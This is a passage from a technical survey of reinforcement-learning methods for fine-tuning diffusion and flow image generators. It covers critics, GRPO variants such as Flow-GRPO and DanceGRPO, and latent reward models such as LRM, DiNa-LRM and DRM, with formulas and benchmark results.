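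$$\mathcal L = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_\phi\big(x_t^{(i)},y^{(i)},t\big)-R^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

The critic starts training before the diffusion model does and continues throughout, so that its predictions keep up with the changing policy. It is a CLIP image encoder with a small output layer. The frozen decoder turns each noisy latent into pixels, noise included, and the encoder processes the resulting image. Extra layers rescale the critic's activations according to the timestep, since the same pattern of noise means different things early and late in denoising.

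With those layers, the critic correctly predicted the object class of the final image from noisy latents 43.25% of the time across all timesteps, compared with 29.75% without them and 5% for guessing. So the better version gets a good deal of information from partly denoised latents, though most of its predictions are still wrong.

On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for concept removal, the critic-based method had the best removal rate of the 11 methods compared, with 95.37% of prompts for the removed object failing to produce a recognizable example. It generated other objects correctly 81.64% of the time, well below the 96.35% achieved by SalUn, which edits selected weights and was the best at preserving other objects. SalUn removed the target in 86.91% of cases. The critic-based method ranked third on the average of the two measures. Its training included no examples of things to keep, which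 may explain some of the errors on other objects.

In a second experiment, Vysotskyi and colleagues trained a model to avoid nudity. On a standard set of prompts, a detector found 40 exposed body parts in its images, compared with 743 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18 for the best method tested. On another set, none of the prompts produced nudity as written, but 9.67% did after an attack program rewrote them, so the model had not lost the concept entirely.

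None of these competing methods uses reinforcement learning, so the benchmarks don't isolate the effect of the critic. A comparison with DDPO on the aesthetic reward comes closer to doing so. The version with a critic reached higher rewards sooner, and its gradients varied less from batch to batch. But it also reused each batch for several updates, which the DDPO runs did not, and Black and colleagues had already found a small gain from reuse alone. Vysotskyi and colleagues use the advantage $R-V_\phi(x_t,y,t)$, so every step gets the same final reward and only the baseline varies, although they describe the critic as supplying a dense signal at every step.

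### What a pixel critic sees early on

Both critics rely on networks that learned from finished pictures, but early in denoising there is no finished picture yet. Zhao and colleagues' reward model takes a reconstruction as input, which near pure noise is only a blurry average of the possible images. ImageReward learned from people's judgments of sharp, complete images, so its training doesn't prepare it to rate such a blur.

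Even a reward model that handled blur perfectly would misjudge the latent's value, because the reward of an averaged image generally differs from the average reward of the possible finished images. Suppose the prompt asks for one cup, and from the current latent the model is equally likely to draw it on the left or on the right. Both finished images would earn the full reward, so the latent's true value is the full reward. The reconstruction averages the two images, so it shows two faint cups and would probably score badly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that substituting one quantity for the other is not valid in general, and the correction network is meant to correct for the difference.

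The cosine weight falls to zero at pure noise, so the critic relies most on the correction network when the reconstruction is least informative. But the correction also comes from an image network, and its input is the noisy latent passed through a decoder trained on clean ones. Vysotskyi and colleagues' critic has the same kind of input at every timestep. Fine-tuning can teach these networks something about noise, as the 43.25% accuracy shows, but they have to learn it from the comparatively few trajectories generated during reward training. A diffusion model's backbone already learned during pretraining to interpret noisy latents at every timestep, which is the main reason to build a critic from it.

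## Training without a critic: Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

In 2025 most researchers stopped using critics instead of building better ones. That May, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) both adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores an image by comparing it with others made from the same prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 later papers in this line of work.

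### Why researchers dropped the critic

GRPO began as a method for training language models on mathematics, and in early 2025 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed how well it could work with simple rewards on the final answer. Liu and colleagues chose it because it needs no value network, which saves memory. Xue and colleagues were more concerned with stability. They wanted to train on over 10,000 prompts, and they write that DDPO and DPOK become unstable on datasets of more than about 100.

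Neither group compared its method with one that uses a critic. Liu and colleagues compared theirs with supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse images. Xue and colleagues compared theirs with DDPO, DPO and ReFL, which differentiates through the reward model. Liu and colleagues also remark that PPO would work on flow models in much the same way. Both groups therefore justified dropping the critic by the memory it saves and by GRPO's record elsewhere.

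GRPO was also a modest change from DDPO, which already subtracted an average reward for each prompt. DDPO collected that average throughout training, as the model changed, whereas GRPO takes it over images that the current model has just made.

### Making the flow sampler random

A flow model's deterministic sampler doesn't provide the step probabilities that policy gradients need. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) therefore adds noise to the sampler and corrects for it, so that the latents at each noise level keep their original distribution.

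Random kicks of strength $\sigma_t$ would on their own spread the latents out, and the network would soon be working on latents noisier than any it saw in training at that timestep. A drift towards more probable latents can cancel this spreading exactly. The score function $\nabla\log p_t$ points in that direction, so the corrected step is

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\,v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\Delta t\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

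The first two terms are the ordinary Euler step, the third is the correction, and the fourth is fresh Gaussian noise. The Fokker–Planck equation, which governs how a probability density changes over time, shows that the third and fourth terms balance for any choice of $\sigma_t$.

The correction needs no extra network because the score can be computed from the velocity prediction. The prediction gives an estimate of the pure noise in the latent, $\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$, and the score is $-\hat x_1/t$. Each step therefore removes slightly more of the estimated noise than the deterministic sampler would, and replaces it with new noise.

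Individual trajectories now differ from the deterministic ones, but the latents have the same distribution at every timestep. The match is exact only with infinitely small steps and a perfect network. In practice, images from 40 random steps look the same as images from 40 deterministic steps, while 10 random steps produce colour shifts and blurred detail.

Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a=0.7$. $\sigma_t$ is then 2.1 at $t=0.9$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$, so most of the randomness enters early, while the layout of the image is still undecided. With $a=0.1$, the images in a group varied too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0 didn't improve results further, and much larger values degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero.

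Each step now samples from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, as in DDPO. The KL penalty again reduces to a squared distance, this time between the trained and original models' predicted velocities.

### One number for each image

With a group of $G$ images for a prompt, GRPO's advantage for image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

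Training then uses $A_i$ in PPO's clipped objective at every step of that image's trajectory.

If the reward is pass-or-fail and six images in a group of 24 pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets 4.80 and each failure gets −0.21, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. If all 24 pass or all 24 fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the group. For a prompt on which 1% of images succeed, this happens about 79% of the time.

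Partial credit makes it less common for all the images in a group to earn the same reward, which would give no training signal. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues base the reward on how close the count is, so an image of four cups earns 0.67 when the prompt specified three. They also give part of the reward for the right objects when the colour or position is wrong.

Generating the groups of images takes most of the compute, so Flow-GRPO cut the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training and kept 40 for testing. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but GRPO only uses how the images in a group compare with each other. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward. Cutting to 5 steps gave no consistent further speedup and sometimes slowed training.

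### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three rewards, with groups of 24. The table also gives a quality score from DeQA, a model that rates distortion and damaged texture and was not used in training. The original model's DeQA score is 4.07.

| Training reward | Before | After, with KL penalty | After, without | Quality, with | Quality, without |
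| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| OCR | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

(PickScore here has a different scale from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 figure given earlier.)

The trained model scored higher on GenEval than GPT-4o, which scored 0.84. Most of the improvement came from placing objects correctly relative to each other (0.24 to 0.99) and from counting (0.50 to 0.95). Some of it carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training on 60 kinds of object raised the score on 20 other kinds from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48, which still leaves more than half of them wrong.

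The KL penalty barely lowered the reward, although it made training take longer. Without the penalty, the model trained on GenEval reached the same score but produced much worse images, while the model trained on PickScore kept its image quality but produced nearly the same image from every starting noise.

### What DanceGRPO added for images

DanceGRPO, by Xue and colleagues, writes the random samplers of diffusion and flow models in a single form so that one algorithm can train both, and applies that algorithm to video as well as images. It uses the same objective and group advantage as Flow-GRPO, with 12 images per prompt, but differs in the details of training.

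All images in a group start from the same noise. The evidence for this choice comes from video, where different starting noise led to instability and reward hacking. Sharing the noise should also help statistically, because the group's average reward then estimates the expected reward from that starting latent, which is what a critic would predict before the first step. However, it also reduces variety within the group.

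When training on several rewards, DanceGRPO computes a separate group advantage for each and adds the advantages. Adding the raw rewards would let the one with the widest spread dominate. On FLUX, a large flow model, training on HPSv2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and the images looked oily. Training with CLIP as a second reward raised HPSv2.1 to 0.343 and GenEval to 0.687.

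DanceGRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.357 for ReFL, 0.297 for DDPO and 0.241 for DPO. ReFL needs a differentiable reward, though, which rules out object counters and text recognizers. When Xue and colleagues applied DDPO's objective to a randomized flow sampler, training diverged every time.

Xue and colleagues leave out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference to performance in their runs. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues also found that removing the penalty made almost no difference to reward, but it reduced image quality and diversity. DanceGRPO also shows a loss of diversity, since different starting noise tends to give similar images after training.

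### What the group costs

GRPO avoids the memory a critic would need, but it has to generate a group of images for each prompt to get a baseline, which a critic can give for a single image. A group of 24 images at 10 steps each takes 240 passes through the network, before any gradient computation.

The training signal in *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* is coarse because both repeat one advantage along the entire trajectory. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point explicitly and proposes updating the model on chunks of neighbouring steps. Like DDPO's running average, a group average is the same at step 1 and step 50, so it lacks the benefit a good critic brings in the later steps.

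Some denoising steps matter more than others. Xue and colleagues trained an image version of the HunyuanVideo model on different subsets of the steps. The first 30% contributed far more than their share, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all of them. In their standard runs, they skip a random 40% of the steps, which saves computation but still gives equal credit to the rest.

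### Credit for single steps, still without a critic

DenseGRPO gives each step a reward of its own. In the account by Liu, He and Li, it takes the model's guess at the finished image before and after a step, scores both guesses with the ordinary reward model, and credits the step with the difference:

$$\Delta r_k = R\big(\hat x_0 \text{ after step } k\big) - R\big(\hat x_0 \text{ before step } k\big)$$

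These gains add up over the trajectory to the final reward minus the reward of the first guess, so they divide up the outcome without adding extra reward. DenseGRPO also adds more sampling noise at timesteps with large gains, so that the model explores most where its choices matter.

The survey reports a PickScore of 23.1 for the method, against 22.5 for Flow-GRPO, and a GenEval score of 0.74 against 0.71. These baselines are well below the 23.31 and 0.95 that Liu and colleagues report for Flow-GRPO, so the results support only a modest gain under one set of conditions. If the guesses come from a single step, as the survey describes, the method also has the problem Zhao and colleagues had with their critic, since a reward model may score the blurred early guesses inaccurately.

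TreeGRPO scores only finished images. It runs the sampler to an intermediate latent, branches there into several continuations with different noise, and finishes all of them. Suppose one branch leads to images scoring 0.9 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8, and another branch from the same latent leads to images scoring 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.3. The two branches share every earlier step, so the gap is credited to the step where they separated. Later noise still affects the scores, but averaging over more finished images reduces its influence.

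Liu, He and Li report that TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times faster at the same alignment quality. Images from the same tree share their early sampling steps, and running these steps only once saves some computation. The average score of the images that descend from a branch point also estimates the value function at that latent. TreeGRPO in effect uses more sampling in place of a critic, though each estimate applies only to one latent.

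### What Flow-GRPO teaches, skill by skill

A rise from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval could mean that the model has learned to draw things it couldn't draw before, or that it now reliably draws what it previously got right only occasionally. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, distinguished between these possibilities using the published Flow-GRPO model. They generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts outside its training set, before and after training, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ images is correct. Their rule for correctness is stricter than GenEval's because it also rejects images with extra objects.

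| Skill | Original, 1 image | Original, 32 images | Trained, 1 image | Trained, 32 images | Original images needed to match one trained image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 128 |
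| Colours on two objects | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |

For the first four skills, the original model could already solve nearly every prompt given enough tries. Training made it succeed more often but let it solve few new prompts, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. Generating 8 images with the original model and using the same automatic judge to pick the best recovers about 90% of the gain from training, excluding spatial relations.

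On spatial relations, by contrast, the original model failed all 32 tries on 31 of the 100 prompts, including simple ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The trained model solves those 31 prompts 93% of the time, a change Zhang and Liu call unlocking. The difficulty was in arranging the objects rather than drawing them. When the original model drew both objects for one of these prompts, it arranged them correctly in 5% of cases, compared with 98% after training.

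A GRPO group with no correctly arranged image contains no information about arrangement, and the model can't search more widely on a hard prompt because the sampler's noise level is fixed. Zhang and Liu suggest that the model improves on such prompts by learning from others. All prompts share the same weights, so if many relation prompts fail for a common reason, successes on the easier ones can correct it for all of them. Other prompts don't help when a failure is specific to one word. For example, the model draws "a purple bear" as a toy, which the object detector classifies as a teddy bear and rejects, and training with the KL penalty never changed that.

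They did not measure whether the gradients for different relation prompts point the same way, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Their own small training runs fit it fairly well. A model trained only on relation prompts improved little after 26,000 images. After 78,000, it solved previously hopeless prompts 45% of the time when it had practised both objects, but only 14% of the time when it had practised neither. Another 17,000 images brought no progress. The model seems to learn the relation object by object, though these were single runs on one GPU.

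Sharpening also makes a model's output less varied. The average visual distance between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of this drop is harmless, since wrong images differ from each other in more ways than right ones do. The drop was largest for spatial relations, where the model learned the skill but used a single stereotyped layout. All these findings rely on the detector that supplied the training reward, and no human raters were used.

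### Unstable likelihood ratios

In Flow-GRPO, the probability ratios $\rho_k$ that PPO clips behave differently from one timestep to the next. They tend to slip below 1, spread out more at some steps than at others, and reach the clipping limits unevenly. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, trace all of this to one quantity:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\sigma_k^2\,\Delta t}, \qquad \log\rho_k \sim \mathcal N\big(-\tfrac12\lambda_k,\ \lambda_k\big)$$

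Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{old}}$ are the means of the next latent under the two policies. The law follows because both steps are Gaussians with the same variance, and $\lambda_k$ is twice the KL divergence between them. The average ratio is always 1, but the typical ratio is $e^{-\lambda_k/2}$. For $\lambda_k=1$ the typical ratio is 0.61, and a few very large ratios bring the average up to 1.

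The formula also explains why the timesteps differ. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the same change in the predicted velocity produces a $\lambda_k$ 81 times larger at $t=0.1$ than at $t=0.9$, because late steps add much less noise. A single clipping range therefore can't suit both early and late steps.

Wang and colleagues estimate $\lambda_k$ during training from values the sampler already has. They use it to recentre and rescale the ratios, and they reduce the weight of any timestep whose $\lambda_k$ exceeds a budget. They mainly compare their method with RatioNorm, which normalizes the observed ratios and comes from an earlier method, GRPO-Guard. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method had an OCR reward of 0.583, compared with 0.563 for RatioNorm, and its images had the higher PickScore on 61% of 762 test prompts.

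The evidence for better image scores is weaker than the mathematical argument for the method. On FLUX, the method tied with plain Flow-GRPO on PickScore, and its differences on OCR and GenEval were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of these comparisons come from single runs. Stabler ratios also don't make the training signal more detailed, since each image still has one advantage. The weights vary by timestep, but they depend on how far the policy has moved, not on how much each step contributed to the reward.

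### Estimating the value gradient by regression

GRPO reduces each image to a single number. The group contains more information than that, because one can also ask how the good images differ from the bad ones. Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, use those differences to estimate the gradient of the value function, meaning the change to a noisy latent that would most increase its expected reward. For a flow model with Gaussian noise,

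$$\nabla V(x_t) = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(x_0, R \mid x_t\big)$$

The covariance is over the finished latents $x_0$ that could follow from $x_t$. If finished latents with a certain feature tend to have higher rewards, the value rises in the direction of that feature. Like the policy gradient, the formula contains no derivative of the reward.

Wang and Pang estimate the direction by regression. They subtract a reference latent from each finished sample and the reference's reward from the sample's reward, then fit a vector $u$ so that $u\cdot(x_0-\bar x_0)$ predicts the difference in reward. Because a latent has tens of thousands of entries and the fit uses a few dozen images at most, they penalize the size of $u$ to keep the fit stable. They then train the model to change its velocity so that its images move along $u$. This requires no likelihood ratios and no gradient through the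 denoising steps.

The choice of images depends on the reward. PickScore changes smoothly, so slight random variations along one trajectory are enough to show which way it rises. GenEval often gives similar images the same score, so for that reward the method generates 24 images from independent noise and, for each of the six worst, fits a direction from the other 23. This second procedure departs further from the theory, because the formula applies to images generated from the same noisy latent, while these share only the prompt. The fitted direction also stays the same along the whole trajectory, so it shows how the image should change but not which step should make the change.

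One model trained on five rewards together reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.92 on OCR and 23.82 on PickScore after 404 GPU-hours. DiffusionNFT, a competing method that trains on contrasts between good and bad images, reached similar or slightly lower scores on most measures. Wang and Pang estimate that it took at least 2,000 GPU-hours. They multiplied its published number of iterations by the time per iteration they measured on their own hardware. In direct comparisons on identical hardware, with one reward at a time, their method reached the same reward levels 2.1 to 6.7 times faster.

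Wang and Pang discard each fitted direction after one update and fit the next from scratch. A learned critic could retain information from earlier batches about which latents lead to good images.

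## Reward models built from diffusion models

A latent reward model scores a noisy latent without decoding it to pixels. Since 2025, several groups have built such models by replacing a pretrained diffusion model's noise prediction with a single score and training the model on people's choices between two images. These models closely resemble critics but estimate a different quantity, and the difference grows as the generator trains.

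To predict noise well, a diffusion backbone must represent what the picture shows. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps it predict which images people prefer, by training the same network on 256×256-pixel images, once from the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and once from random weights. After one pass through the data, the pretrained version picked the image people preferred in 71.9% of pairs from HPDv3, a large preference dataset. The version trained from random weights reached 63.0% after three passes, compared with 50% for guessing.

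### The Latent Reward Model

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced the Latent Reward Model (LRM) in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*. They built versions from two UNets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. LRM takes features from the downsampling half and the middle of the UNet and averages them over all positions in the picture. The text encoder turns the prompt into a single vector, and the score is the scaled cosine similarity between this vector and the picture features, as in CLIP. The picture features depended too little on the prompt, so LRM also runs the UNet with a blank prompt and multiplies the difference between the features with and without the prompt by 7.5, as in classifier-free guidance.

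The training data come from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image pairs in which people marked the one they preferred. The training program encodes both images, adds noise at the same random timestep $t$, and minimizes

$$L = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(S(x_t^w,t,y)-S(x_t^l,t,y)\big)$$

where $S$ is the score, $x_t^w$ the noised winner and $x_t^l$ the noised loser. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one image beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

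People judged the clean images, though, and noise can hide the reason for their choice. If an image won because of its fine detail but matched the prompt less well, only the mismatch may be visible after heavy noising. Such conflicts are common, with the winner scoring below the loser on either aesthetics or CLIP in more than 70% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs, about 169,000 of 512,000, in which the winner was at least as good as the loser on two measures of prompt agreement and at most slightly worse on aesthetics.

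The choice of filter strongly affects what LRM rewards. When the filter also required the winning image to be at least as good as the losing one on aesthetics, the resulting generators produced more attractive images (an aesthetic score of 6.39 instead of 5.95) but had a lower GenEval score (0.458 instead of 0.484). LRM's scores therefore partly reflect the automatic scorers used in the filter, as well as the preferences of the people who chose the images.

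### Latent Preference Optimization

Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) uses LRM to train a generator one denoising step at a time. From the current noisy latent $x_{t+1}$, the sampler draws four candidates for the next one. LRM scores them, and if the best and the worst are far enough apart, they become a training pair. The loss is direct preference optimization applied to a single step:

$$L = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t^w\mid x_{t+1},y)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(x_t^w\mid x_{t+1},y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_t^l\mid x_{t+1},y)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(x_t^l\mid x_{t+1},y)}\right)$$

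Lowering this loss makes the better candidate more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the original model $\pi_{\text{pre}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the original. Both candidates start from the same latent, so the difference between them comes entirely from the step being trained. The loop does not decode any latents into images.

An earlier method, Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO), worked in much the same way but scored decoded guesses at the finished image. Its scores were unreliable near pure noise, so it left out the noisiest quarter of the timesteps. But these early denoising steps, when a picture's layout and style take shape, matter most. When LPO trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on timesteps from 750 to 950 out of 1,000, the model scored 0.483 on GenEval, almost the same as when it was trained on all of them (0.484). Training only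 on timesteps up to 200 lowered the score to 0.401, below the original model's 0.426.

On SDXL, LPO raised the GenEval score from 0.494 to 0.593, compared with 0.578 for Diffusion-DPO, which trains on the human choices directly. Five expert raters also preferred LPO's images to those from Diffusion-DPO and SPO, although its lead on prompt agreement was small. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, training LPO's reward model and generator took 23 GPU-hours in total, compared with 80 for SPO and 240 for Diffusion-DPO.

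A latent reward model (LRM) only works with generators that share its latent space. The LRM built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same encoder, from 0.486 to 0.560 on GenEval. On SDXL, which has a different encoder, the same LRM lowered the score from 0.494 to 0.409.

### DiNa-LRM

LRM's main use is to compare unfinished images within one training method. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiNa-LRM, a general reward model designed to score finished images, as HPSv2.1 does, but without decoding them. DiNa-LRM trains on noisy latents and adds some noise even to finished latents before scoring them.

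DiNa-LRM uses the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and reads picture and text features from three of them. A small network rescales and shifts these features according to the timestep, which gives the scoring head direct information about the noise level. The head has four learned query vectors. Each uses attention to gather information from the picture and text tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the score. The head then averages the four results and converts the average to a score. Replacing the learned queries with a simple average of the features lowers average accuracy on four test sets only from 71.5% to 71.0%.

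The loss takes more account of noise than LRM's does. It follows Thurstone's model of judgment, in which a person perceives each image's quality with a random Gaussian error. DiNa-LRM makes that error larger at higher noise levels:

$$P(x_t^w \text{ beats } x_t^l) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x_t^w,t,y)-r(x_t^l,t,y)}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2+0.01)}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score difference of 0.5 gives a probability near 1 at $t=0$, 73% at $t=0.4$ and 61% at $t=0.9$. Training adds the same noise to both images and minimizes $1-\sqrt{P}$. Unlike a logarithmic loss, this loss cannot exceed 1, which limits the influence of mislabelled pairs.

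Liu, Yang and colleagues trained on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, drawing the noise level uniformly between 0 and 1. Training on the full range of noise levels helped even for judging finished images. A model trained only on clean latents did well on HPDv3's own test set (74.4%) but reached just 59.2% on HPDv2, an older dataset. Training on all noise levels raised HPDv2 accuracy to 78.7%, and scaling the error with the noise raised it to 82.1%. DiNa-LRM scores images most accurately when it adds a moderate amount of noise to them, with $t$ between about 0.3 and 0.7. Combining features from three noise levels improves its average accuracy by another point.

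DiNa-LRM was tested as a training signal for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using ReFL. Over 150 training steps, PickScore, which wasn't used in training, rose faster than it did with HPSv3, a reward model built on a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). Working in latent space halved the peak memory. DiNa-LRM also worked as the reward in a variant of Flow-GRPO, though in long runs the image model eventually added people to scenes that didn't call for them.

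### DRM and step-by-step rewards

DRM, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, also starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It removes the last three transformer layers, leaving about 2 billion parameters, and arranges the remaining image features in a grid. A small convolutional network and a pooling layer reduce the grid to one score. Like LRM, DRM is trained with a Bradley–Terry loss at random timesteps. Training updates all its weights and uses 1.4 million pairs from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and the ImageReward dataset.

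The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scores the preferred image higher.

| Reward model | Built from | ImageReward pairs | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | CLIP | 62.7% | 79.4% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3, 2 billion parameters | Vision-language model | 57.9% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3, 7 billion parameters | Vision-language model | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| LRM | SDXL | 60.4% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
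| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 61.8% | 84.3% | 74.9% |
| DRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 64.1% | 82.2% | 74.0% |

The figures for DRM and the smaller HPSv3 come from the DRM paper, and the rest come from the DiNa-LRM paper. Where both papers tested the same model, their results differ by at most slightly more than a point. The two newer diffusion-based models beat a vision-language model of similar size and come close to one that is more than three times larger. LRM does much worse, and on HPDv3 it is barely better than guessing. It reached 69.3% on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset it was trained on, compared with 71.9% for PickScore, so it seems to have learned that dataset without generalizing well.

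Much of the progress since LRM may come from better data. Liu, Yang and colleagues rebuilt DiNa-LRM on SDXL, LRM's own backbone, and it averaged 71.6% against LRM's 61.7%. They attribute the gain to their training objective, but their version also had nearly five times as many training pairs, from a newer collection. Larger backbones didn't help. A version built on FLUX, with 12 billion parameters, averaged 69.9%. They suspect the preference data are the main limit.

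DRM's accuracy on HPDv3 falls from 74.0% on clean latents to 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750. Its scores are therefore still useful quite early in denoising, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues use them in Step-GRPO, a version of GRPO that gives each step its own reward. Step-GRPO draws six candidates for the next latent from the current one, scores them with DRM, and computes GRPO's usual advantage from those scores. Each group consists of alternatives for a single step instead of finished images.

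| Training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| HPSv3 with ordinary GRPO | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM with ordinary GRPO | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM with Step-GRPO | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Step-GRPO gave the best scores and raised the DRM reward about 3.5 times faster per GPU-hour than ordinary GRPO. But using DRM to give one reward per image was enough to achieve most of the gain on HPSv3. Training on DRM raised HPSv3 more than training on HPSv3 itself did, so the HPSv3 run had probably not finished improving. All the scores come from automatic metrics.

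Step-GRPO does not require rewards for finished images. It resembles an advantage estimate with $\lambda=0$, since all the credit comes from predictions and any error in them directly affects the update. DRM's measured accuracy may also overstate how well it ranks Step-GRPO's candidates. The test pairs are separate images that can differ in many ways, while the candidates differ only in the noise added at one step and are probably much harder to rank.

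DRM can also improve images without training. In step-wise sampling, the sampler draws several candidates at every step and continues from the one with the highest DRM score. With six candidates, the HPSv3 score rose from 8.95 to 9.49 and the ImageReward score from 1.01 to 1.15, with no loss of variety between images. Each image took 9.8 seconds instead of 2.9. One could generate three complete images in that time and keep the best, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues don't report testing this simpler alternative.

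### An expected label is not always a value

LRM, DiNa-LRM and DRM all learn from finished images with noise added. It's easy to take their scores for values, because both say something about how good the finished picture will be. Their definitions differ in which finished pictures they average over. Suppose that a program $R$ scores every training image, and that a network learns to predict this score from the noised version by minimizing squared error. With enough data it learns

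$$m(x_t,y)=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[R(x_0)\mid x_t,y\big]$$

This is the average score of the training images that could have become the noisy latent when noise was added. The value, $V^\pi(x_t,y)$, is instead the average score of the images that the current generator would make from that latent.

*Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines value the same way for models that generate actions. Only the finished action affects the environment, so the value of a noisy action is the average value of the finished actions made from it.

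*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses the squared-error method directly. It connects the early layers of a frozen diffusion backbone to the later layers of an existing reward model such as CLIP, choosing the layers whose features a linear map can best match. It then trains the combined network on noised images to predict the original reward, which took about 10 GPU-hours for CLIP and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The paper calls the result a value function and notes that training on the generator's own trajectories would have the same best solution if the generator were exact.

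That condition requires the training images to follow the same distribution as the generator's output, and denoising to exactly reverse the noising process. Each noisy latent then corresponds to the same mixture of finished images under noising and denoising, so $m$ and $V^\pi$ are equal. A deterministic sampler breaks this equality even with a perfect network, because it turns each noisy latent into one image. The latent's value is that image's reward, while $m$ averages over all the images that could have been noised into that latent. Flow-GRPO's random sampler also fails to meet the condition. It gives the latents the right distribution at each timestep, but it reverses the noising process exactly only with $a=\sqrt2$, about twice the setting Flow-GRPO uses.

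Reward training then makes the two quantities differ. Suppose that when a noised training image matches a particular latent, the original image shows the required three cups 30% of the time. If training raises the share of three-cup images generated from that latent to 90%, the latent's value rises to 0.9, while $m$ stays at 0.3. The generator also starts to produce latents that rarely resemble noised training images, and the network's predictions for those latents are based on little data.

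The effect of an outdated estimate depends on how the training method uses the score. If the method uses it as a baseline, the estimate only adds noise to the gradient. In the cup example, subtracting 0.3 from a pass-or-fail reward leaves an average squared advantage of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the correct value. If the method uses the score to decide which step was better, an outdated score can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose one candidate latent had a 30% chance of success in the training data and another had 40%, but the current generator succeeds 90% of the time from the first and 60% from the second. Step-GRPO with a frozen reward model would then favour the worse candidate.

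Models trained on pairs are further still from a value function. Their loss depends only on score differences, so adding any number to all scores for a given prompt and timestep leaves it unchanged. This does not affect LPO and Step-GRPO, which compare candidates at the same timestep. However, a temporal-difference residual subtracts the score at one timestep from the score at another, so it would be arbitrary. The scale of the scores can also change with noise. In DiNa-LRM, the average score gap between the preferred and the rejected image grows from 0.27 at $t=0.01$ to 1.41 at $t=0.8$. True values would move closer together as noise increases, because a noisier latent carries less information about how the image will turn out.

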